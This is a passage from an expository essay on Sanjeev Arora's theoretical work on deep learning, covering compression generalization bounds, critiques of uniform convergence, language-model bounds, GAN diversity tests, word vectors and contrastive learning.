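
for every training example, where ‖Aᵢ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example above, ‖A‖_F is about 14.1, so the cushion is 10/14.1, or 0.71. For an input with no special alignment it would be about 0.1. The *interlayer cushion* μᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the whole stretch of network from layer i to layer j. The matrix is then the Jacobian, which describes how small changes at layer i affect layer j. The bound uses the smallest interlayer cushion for each starting layer i, written μᵢ→.

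Because the higher layers damp noise, one can replace a layer's matrix A with a rough copy. Before seeing the data, one draws k random matrices M₁, …, M_k with entries +1 and −1. For each Mⱼ, one multiplies A by Mⱼ entry by entry, adds up the products, and stores the sum. The copy is the average of the matrices Mⱼ, each weighted by its sum. Its error behaves like random noise, so the layers above shrink it, and a small k is enough. Only the k stored sums count as parameters, because the random matrices do not depend on the data.

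For a fully connected net with d layers, this compression gives the capacity

C ≈ (c²d² max‖f(x)‖²/γ²) · Σᵢ 1/(μᵢ² μᵢ→²)

up to logarithms. Here f(x) is the network's output, and c is the largest factor by which the nonlinear function shrinks a layer's vector. The test error of the compressed net is at most about √(C/N) plus the fraction of training examples on which the original net's score for the correct label fails to beat every other score by γ. The proof also requires the network to respond almost linearly to the errors that compression creates. Arora and colleagues checked this on VGG-19 and extended the theorem to convolutional nets.

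Ignoring depth, logarithms and constants, they estimated effective parameter counts for seven of VGG-19's layers. Layer 12 had about 22,700 effective parameters, slightly under 1% of its actual 2.36 million. But layer 6 had 3.5 million, nearly six times its actual number. The seven layers together had about 4.2 million, which makes √(C/N) about 9 without counting the other layers. The bound was still vacuous, although it improved on the best earlier one they compared, which gave a capacity of around 10¹⁵.

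Changes in the bound matched the network's behavior better than its value did. The bound kept improving after the training error had almost reached zero, and so did the test error. Another network, AlexNet, had larger cushions after training on true labels than on random ones.

Arora did not think the puzzle was solved. According to Abel, he said in Stockholm that the bounds were too weak to explain how VGG-19 generalizes from 50,000 photographs, and that nobody knew why trained nets are noise stable. He expected that a better argument would have to use more properties of the training algorithm or the data. The theorem also covered only the compressed net, and Arora and his coauthors left extending it to the original net for future work.

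### When more data makes the bound worse

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that the whole approach might be flawed. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits with training sets of different sizes N. The test error fell roughly as 1/N^0.43, but two well-known bounds grew at least as fast as N^0.68, because the weights moved further from their starting values with more examples to fit. The batch size was 1, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) includes the compression bound among those that can fail to reflect the benefit of more data.

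They traced the problem to uniform convergence, the requirement that training and test error be close for every model in a class at once. Their simplest counterexample is a linear classifier trained on N examples. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. The second is a Gaussian noise vector with an expected squared length of 32 in D dimensions, where D is much larger than N. One pass of gradient descent from zero sets the weights on the first part to 2Nu and the weights on the second part to the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

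On a new input, the first part contributes 4y to the output. The new noise is almost perpendicular to the stored noise and contributes almost nothing, so the classifier is nearly always right. On a training input, the stored noise adds about 32y, making the output about 36y. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed set is just as likely a sample as the original.

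A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small fraction of unlucky samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and together these are too many to exclude. The bound is therefore close to 1 even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent produces, all with tiny test error. Nagarajan and Kolter also found such bad samples for a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to separate two concentric spheres.

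The result is a serious problem for the extension Arora's group had hoped for. Deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound, but in this example no uniform convergence argument can transfer that bound to the original classifier. The result does not cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights, and it applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can differ from training error in either direction. A truly one-sided bound could avoid the problem, but Nagarajan and Kolter knew of no easy way to get one, and they showed that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in their examples too.

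### Bounds for language models

Later researchers accepted the restriction to compressed models and tried to make the bounds small enough to be informative. They mostly used a weighted version of the film-review count. Before seeing the data, assign each possible model h a probability P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/(2N))

where Δ is the range of the loss. If T models are equally likely, log 1/P(h) is simply log T. If shorter computer files get higher probability, it is about 0.69 times the size of the model's compressed file in bits. For example, an image classifier that fits into 5,000 bits and learns from 50,000 photographs has a gap of at most about 0.19, however many parameters it had before compression.

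Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. The loss was the average number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word) using the model's predictions. To cap this loss, which otherwise has no upper limit, they mixed each prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. Their bound for a compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters was 12.12 bits, compared with 15.62 for pure guessing. But the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and its measured loss on held-out documents was 10.53 bits. The ordinary GPT-2 had a loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was vacuous at 70.76.

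The data points in that bound were whole documents. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead counted tokens, which are far more numerous but not independent. Using a theorem for dependent sequences and a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for versions of LLaMA2-70B stored at two to four bits per weight. At two bits, the file has about 140 billion bits, and the square root is about 0.2. These models write good text, but the guarantee covers only the loss on new next tokens after contexts from the dataset, not after new contexts.

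*Requential Coding* (2026) improves on a 2025 method by Marc Finzi and colleagues that stored each weight in about four bits. It uses training data generated by models to find much shorter codes. Among models trained once on the same two billion tokens, larger models have both better bounds on next-token loss and better actual test loss.

Other recent bounds use different losses, and often cover only the part of a system that was fitted to the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) bounds the average reward of language models trained on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, by compressing only the update to an already trained model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers the choice of a prompt, with the model's weights fixed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026)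 covers models that grade outputs, with a loss between 0 and 1.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses almost the same counting argument as Arora. An AI agent that does machine learning research may overfit the validation data it tests its ideas on. If it must pass on its findings in a message of at most B tokens from a vocabulary V, there are at most |V|^(B+1) possible messages. The logarithm of that number limits how much any model rebuilt from the message and the training data can overfit.

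### Whether generalization needs a new theory

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, concludes from bounds like these that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". In his view, the mistake was to measure the size of the whole class of models, because a very flexible class is harmless if training prefers its simple members. Arora had used a degree-20 curve through ten points as an example of overfitting. Wilson fits a degree-150 polynomial, penalizing the coefficients of higher-degree terms more heavily. The curve stays simple when the data are simple, but it can still fit pure noise.

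Wilson also uses a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' experiment on partly random labels. Compression bounds can distinguish true labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorized them will almost never fit into a smaller file. With that number, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 1.07, which is vacuous because error rates can't differ by more than 1. For true labels, Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, a CIFAR-10 test error of at most 16.6% for a network with millions of parameters.

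Wilson disagrees with Arora's later emphasis on the path of training. He thinks that solutions that generalize well vastly outnumber the other solutions that fit the data, so almost any method will find one. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent. If that holds for large networks, the optimizer's bias can improve predictions but is not necessary for good ones. Random search is far too slow to test this on the networks people use.

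Wilson's bounds apply to any compressible network, but they do not explain why training produces such networks. He calls it an open question why larger models seem to compress better, and Lotfi and colleagues also found the mechanism unclear. Arora left a similar question open in Stockholm when he asked why trained networks are stable to noise.

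## What machines can learn without labels

The goal of learning from labeled data is to label new examples correctly, and that goal is clear even where nobody can explain how networks reach it. Researchers disagree about what a machine should learn from data without labels. Arora suspected that much of human learning happens without them. In the congress article, he gave the example of a traveler who sees an unfamiliar bird on another continent and can describe it and relate it to birds seen before, without hearing its name.

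### The hidden-description account

The usual account assumes that every datapoint x has a short description h that nobody recorded. If x is an array of pixels, h might be "white bird with long legs and long beak". One supposes that x and h come from a joint distribution p(x, h; θ) and picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable, by maximizing

Σᵢ log p(xᵢ; θ)

where p(x; θ) is the sum of p(x, h; θ) over all possible h. Bayes' rule then recovers the description:

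p(h | x) = p(h) p(x | h) / p(x)

This sometimes works very well. *Toward Theoretical Understanding of Deep Learning* (Arora, Brukhim and colleagues, 2018), the notes to Arora's course that autumn, mentions a classic study of crabs on an island. One of the crabs' measurements followed a mixture of two normal distributions rather than a single one, which had implications for their evolution. Here h is the group a crab belongs to. If the groups are equally common, with average widths of 10 and 14 and a standard deviation of 1, a crab of width 11 has a 98% probability of belonging to the narrower group.

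In Stockholm, Arora pointed to a possible flaw in this account for data like photographs. The description h is meant to replace x in some later task, such as telling dogs from cats. Computing it requires p(h | x), which depends on the whole joint distribution. Training yields only an approximation q(h | x), and a classifier that works on the true descriptions may fail on the approximate ones. By Pinsker's inequality, if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p is at most 2ε², the two lead to different answers at most a fraction ε of the time. For this bound to guarantee a fraction of at most 1%, the divergence must be at most 0.0002.

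Arora's last premise was that real training falls far short of such accuracy. The assumed family of distributions is only roughly right for photographs, and even for fairly simple families the computation can be intractable, so practitioners rely on heuristics. A model can also get a good likelihood score without learning what kind of object a photograph shows. Suppose it needs 3 bits for each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, or about 9,200 bits. The class of the object accounts for at most 3.3 of those bits, so the model could miss the class completely and lose less than 0.04% of its score.

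Pinsker's inequality shows that high accuracy is enough for a model to produce useful descriptions, but not that it is necessary, so a crude model may still produce them. The argument takes away the guarantee that the method works, but does not prove that it fails. According to Abel, Arora concluded that the field should define unsupervised learning by its "utility", meaning that a representation is good if it makes later tasks easier.

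### Can a GAN learn a distribution?

GANs were a good test of how much a training objective guarantees, because they drop likelihood, which tends to favor fuzzy images. In one common version, a generator G turns a random seed s into an image, a discriminator D gives every image a score between 0 and 1, and the two train against each other on

min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(s))]

where x is a real image. The generator wins when the difference is close to zero and further training of the discriminator does not help. With an unlimited discriminator and unlimited data, a win would mean that the generator had learned the distribution of real images.

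*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that a win means much less when the discriminator has a limited size, because some generator can beat a discriminator with N parameters while producing only about N log N distinct images. The proof uses the same union bound as the film-review model, applied to discriminators instead of weight vectors. The generator memorizes m random real images and outputs each equally often. After rounding their parameters, there are roughly (N/ε)^N different discriminators. Once m exceeds about N log(N/ε)/ε², it is therefore very likely that all of them give the memorized images an average score within ε of their average for all real images.

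For a discriminator with a million parameters, N log N is about 14 million (leaving out constants and the factor 1/ε²). That is far fewer images than the possible combinations of face, hair, pose, expression and lighting. More training data does not help, because the discriminator's size sets the limit.

An unlimited discriminator has the opposite problem. In high dimensions, it can distinguish two samples of any practical size from the same Gaussian, so it would penalize even a perfect generator for sampling noise. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai, Ma and Risteski, 2018) shows that a GAN can in principle learn the true distribution from a moderate number of samples if its discriminators are good at telling apart the particular distributions its generators can produce.

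Arora and colleagues also showed that a mixture of a modest number of small generators can fool a discriminator of limited capacity, whatever the real distribution is. This result led them to train several generators together. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five achieved an Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for a single generator and 7.34 for a single network with five times the parameters.

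### The birthday test

The theorem shows that a generator can win with few images, but not that real training ends there. Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of generated pictures to check. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found a shortcut in the birthday paradox. If a generator produces M distinct images equally often, a sample of s images contains a repeat with probability of about

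1 − e^(−s²/(2M))

With 365 possible birthdays and 23 people, the chance that two people share a birthday is just over one half. Similarly, a sample of √M images drawn from M equally likely ones contains a repeat about 39% of the time, and the chance reaches 50% at about 1.18√M images. Repeats in small samples therefore indicate that M is small. In practice, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, and a person decides whether any are duplicates.

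Arora and Zhang tried this on GANs trained on CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. For DCGAN, a standard design, a sample of about 400 generated faces had an even chance of containing a duplicate. They estimated that the number of distinct faces was below 400², or 160,000; the formula gives about 115,000. Arora's later slides use a sample of 500, which gives an estimate of 250,000. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better, despite its theoretical motivation. ALI, which also trains an encoder that maps images back to codes, needed about 1,000 samples for an even chance of a duplicate, which gives an estimate of a million faces.

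On CIFAR-10 they tested a Stacked GAN, then the best generator for that dataset, one class at a time. Duplicates appeared in batches of 500 airplane images, but batches of only 50 were enough for frogs. The frog result suggests that the network could produce about 2,500 distinct frogs, fewer than the 6,000 in the dataset. The networks weren't simply copying training images, since the closest ones looked quite different from the duplicates. In a rough experiment with discriminators of different sizes, diversity grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before leveling off, as the theorem would suggest.

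*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the test's birthday calculation assumes that all outcomes are equally likely. If one image came up 10% of the time and all others were unique, a sample of 20 would contain a repeat about 61% of the time, however many different images the generator could produce. Arora and Zhang acknowledged this but argued that such an uneven generator would be defective. The test also depends on human judgment and sharp pictures, so it did not work for variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator with blurry output. It was inconclusive for pictures of bedrooms. A better similarity measure could only find more duplicates, so in this respect the test's estimates of diversity are upper bounds.

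ALI's extra diversity suggested that an encoder might help and perhaps yield useful codes. But Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, the 2018 conference paper on the birthday test, that ALI's objective allows the same collapse. They also proved that the objective can be close to its best value even when the codes are meaningless. Given Arora's argument about usefulness, the result about codes was more damaging than the one about collapse.

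Arora (2021) reports in *Opening the black box of deep learning* that two other groups had confirmed the lack of diversity by 2019, one of them in newer models. Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they have no discriminator.

### Word and sentence vectors

For text, Arora argued that much simpler methods already gave useful representations. These methods rely on an old idea in linguistics, that the words appearing around a word determine its meaning. To illustrate this, Arora (2019) asked his audience in *Theory for representation learning* to think of a word that occurs with "cow", "drink", "babies" and "calcium".

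The word2vec method gives each word w a vector v_w with a few hundred coordinates and trains the vectors to predict a missing word from its neighbors. With five neighbors w₁, …, w₅, the probability of w is proportional to

exp(v_w · (v_w₁ + … + v_w₅)/5)

The resulting vectors can be used to solve many simple analogies, though far from all. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", one searches 100,000 words for the one whose vector is closest to v_king + v_woman − v_man, and finds "queen". (The formula printed in the congress article has two signs reversed.) In a toy version with two coordinates, if man is (1, 0), woman (1, 1) and king (5, 0), the answer should lie near (5, 1).

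Arora and four coauthors proposed an explanation in 2016, which he outlined in January 2018 in *How can machines learn without supervision?* In their model, a writer's topic is a vector c that drifts slowly, and the writer produces word w, whose vector is v_w, with probability proportional to exp(c · v_w). If the word vectors point evenly in all directions, v_w · v_w′ is roughly proportional to the logarithm of how much more often w and w′ occur together than chance would predict.

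Now suppose that any third word u favors "king" over "queen" by about the same ratio as it favors "man" over "woman". Taking logarithms gives

v_u · (v_king − v_queen) ≈ v_u · (v_man − v_woman)

Since the vectors v_u point in all directions, the two differences must be nearly equal, as solving the analogy requires. The drifting topic is itself a hidden description, but Arora used it to explain a method that already worked, rather than to argue in advance that a method would work.

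Arora, Yingyu Liang and Ma built sentence vectors by taking a weighted average of each sentence's word vectors, with low weights for common words such as "the", and then removing the direction that sentences share regardless of topic. On many tasks these vectors did as well as vectors from neural networks, and they were very fast to compute.

In Stockholm, Arora used compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that averaging a sentence's word vectors may lose little information. Let x be a review's vector of word counts. Adding up the review's word vectors is the same as computing Ax, where A is the matrix whose columns are the word vectors for the whole vocabulary. A review with 50 different words has only 50 nonzero counts out of 100,000. If A is a suitable random matrix, x can then be recovered exactly from an Ax with roughly a few hundred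 coordinates, by finding the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that gives the same Ax.

A classifier can work from Ax without recovering x. With a penalty on large weights, the best linear classifier is a combination of the training examples, so its prediction depends only on dot products between reviews, which the matrix A nearly preserves. Robert Calderbank and colleagues had used this to show that a linear classifier does almost as well on Ax as on x. The theorem does not directly cover trained word vectors, because they are not random. It also compares the compressed vector only with word counts, which already ignore word order.

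### Predicting one part from the rest

The congress article drew a wider lesson from word2vec. Arora described the full probabilistic treatment as computationally hard and called it "a more successful approach" to predict part of a datapoint from the rest. Split x into its first three quarters, x₁, and its last quarter, x₂, and train a network f to minimize

Σᵢ ‖x₂ᵢ − f(x₁ᵢ)‖²

A short description h of the whole could in principle be inferred from x₁ and would help predict x₂. To predict well, the network must capture some version of h, even though nobody specifies what h looks like. Ordinary supervised training works because x₂ serves as the label.

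Later language models train in a similar way. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(w₁, …, w_n) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_n | w₁, …, w_{n−1})

Instead of one split there is one at every position, so a text of 1,000 tokens provides 999 prediction problems.

Arora was describing an established idea, not forecasting these models. In his slides, he credits next-word networks from 2003 and 2008. McAllester (2017), in *Unsupervised and Predictive Learning*, taught his students to think of the next word as a "label", and applied the same idea to predicting the colors of a grayscale image and the next frame of a video. The congress article uses word vectors as its example and does not suggest that scaling up prediction would produce a general-purpose system.

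Next-token training adjusts a network to make the observed text as probable as possible, so it is also a form of maximum likelihood, the principle Arora had found unreliable, but it needs no assumption about h. It was still unclear why a network that predicts well should also have learned something useful for other tasks, and Arora worked on that question over the next few years.

### A theory of contrastive learning

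In 2019 Arora and four coauthors analyzed contrastive learning, which trains a network f to give similar inputs similar vectors. In QuickThoughts, a method for text, a sentence x comes with its neighbor x⁺ and a random sentence x⁻. Training minimizes the average of

log₂(1 + exp(−f(x) · (f(x⁺) − f(x⁻))))

so f(x) · f(x⁺) should be large and f(x) · f(x⁻) small. Nothing here mentions the later task. To connect them, Arora assumed that the world consists of hidden classes. A similar pair is two independent draws from one random class, and x⁻ is a draw from another random class, which may happen to be the same one. The later task is to tell apart two different classes, chosen with the same probabilities, from a few labeled examples.

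The basic guarantee follows in two steps. The loss is convex, so replacing f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) by the average vectors of their classes can only lower its expected value. What remains is the loss of a simple classifier that compares f(x) with two class averages, except when both classes are the same. That happens with some probability t, and the loss is then exactly 1. If L is the contrastive loss, the average classification loss is therefore at most

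(L − t)/(1 − t)

With 100 equally likely classes, the chance t that two random examples share a class is 0.01. A contrastive loss of 0.2 then guarantees a classification loss of at most 0.192. Each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the classifier is wrong at most 19.2% of the time on average. With few classes, t is large, so the contrastive loss cannot be small, and the guarantee also requires the vectors within each class to lie close together.

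To test the theory, Arora's group treated each of 3,029 Wikipedia articles as a class and took 200 sentences from each. Contrastive features worked well on these sentences with only five labeled examples per class, but on photographs they fell further behind features trained with labels. The theory also led the group to compare blocks of several similar examples instead of pairs, and this predicted whether film reviews were positive more accurately than QuickThoughts did.

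The weakest assumption is that similar pairs are independent draws from a class. In image training, a pair usually consists of two altered versions of one photograph, which have much more in common than photographs of two random dogs. In 2022 Nikunj Saunshi, Arora and six others showed why this difference matters. If the altered versions of different photographs never coincide, one can shuffle the vectors among the photographs, for example by giving a dog's vector to a truck. The contrastive loss stays the same, but the features become useless. No guarantee based on the loss alone can exclude this, so a theory must include inductive bias, which is the tendency of the network and its training method to produce some functions rather than others. In their experiments, networks with similar contrastive losses differed in how useful their features were.

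### From next words to other skills

In 2020 Saunshi, Sadhika Malladi and Arora observed that many classification tasks can be rewritten as next-word prediction. For example, one can classify a film review by adding "I think the movie was" and checking whether "good" or "terrible" is the more likely next word. They called a task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. Arora reported that in practice the probabilities of 10 to 20 words were enough.

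A language model does not learn all those probabilities exactly. It turns the text into a vector of, say, 1,000 coordinates and compares this with a vector for each word, so it cannot match every possible distribution over 50,000 words. At the best setting, however, the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities, equals the average under the true ones. If synonyms have similar vectors, confusing "great" with "terrific" hardly changes the average, while confusing "great" with "terrible" does. The average therefore keeps what the classifier needs. Saunshi and colleagues proved that the classification loss is at most

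τ + O(√ε)

where τ measures how natural the task is and ε is how far the model's next-word loss is above the best possible. As with Pinsker's inequality, the square root makes this demanding, since cutting the second term by a factor of 10 means cutting ε by a factor of 100. But next words are visible in the data, unlike hidden descriptions, so researchers can at least measure progress. The theorem takes for granted that a task is natural, which is plausible for the tone of a review but much less so for a long calculation.

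In 2023, Arora and Anirudh Goyal tried to explain how larger models acquire more complex abilities. They assumed the empirical scaling laws, under which using about ten times the parameters and data roughly halves the avoidable part of the next-word loss. They also made a more important assumption, that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills and that avoidable loss reflects failures to use them. If a model fails at each skill 4% of the time, it fails at a pair about 8% of the time. Halving the failure rate for each skill to 2% makes pairs about as reliable as single skills were before. By this argument, a model ten times larger handles combinations of twice as many skills equally well, including combinations absent from its training data. An obvious objection is that real text does not combine skills at random. Legal vocabulary, for example, goes with legal reasoning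 and rarely with rhyme. Later in 2023, Arora's group tested the prediction with Skill-Mix, in which a model must write a short text that combines several randomly chosen skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. A hundred skills can form about 75 million groups of five, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of them in training. The result supports the prediction that models can combine skills in new ways, but it does not test the assumption that text combines skills at random.
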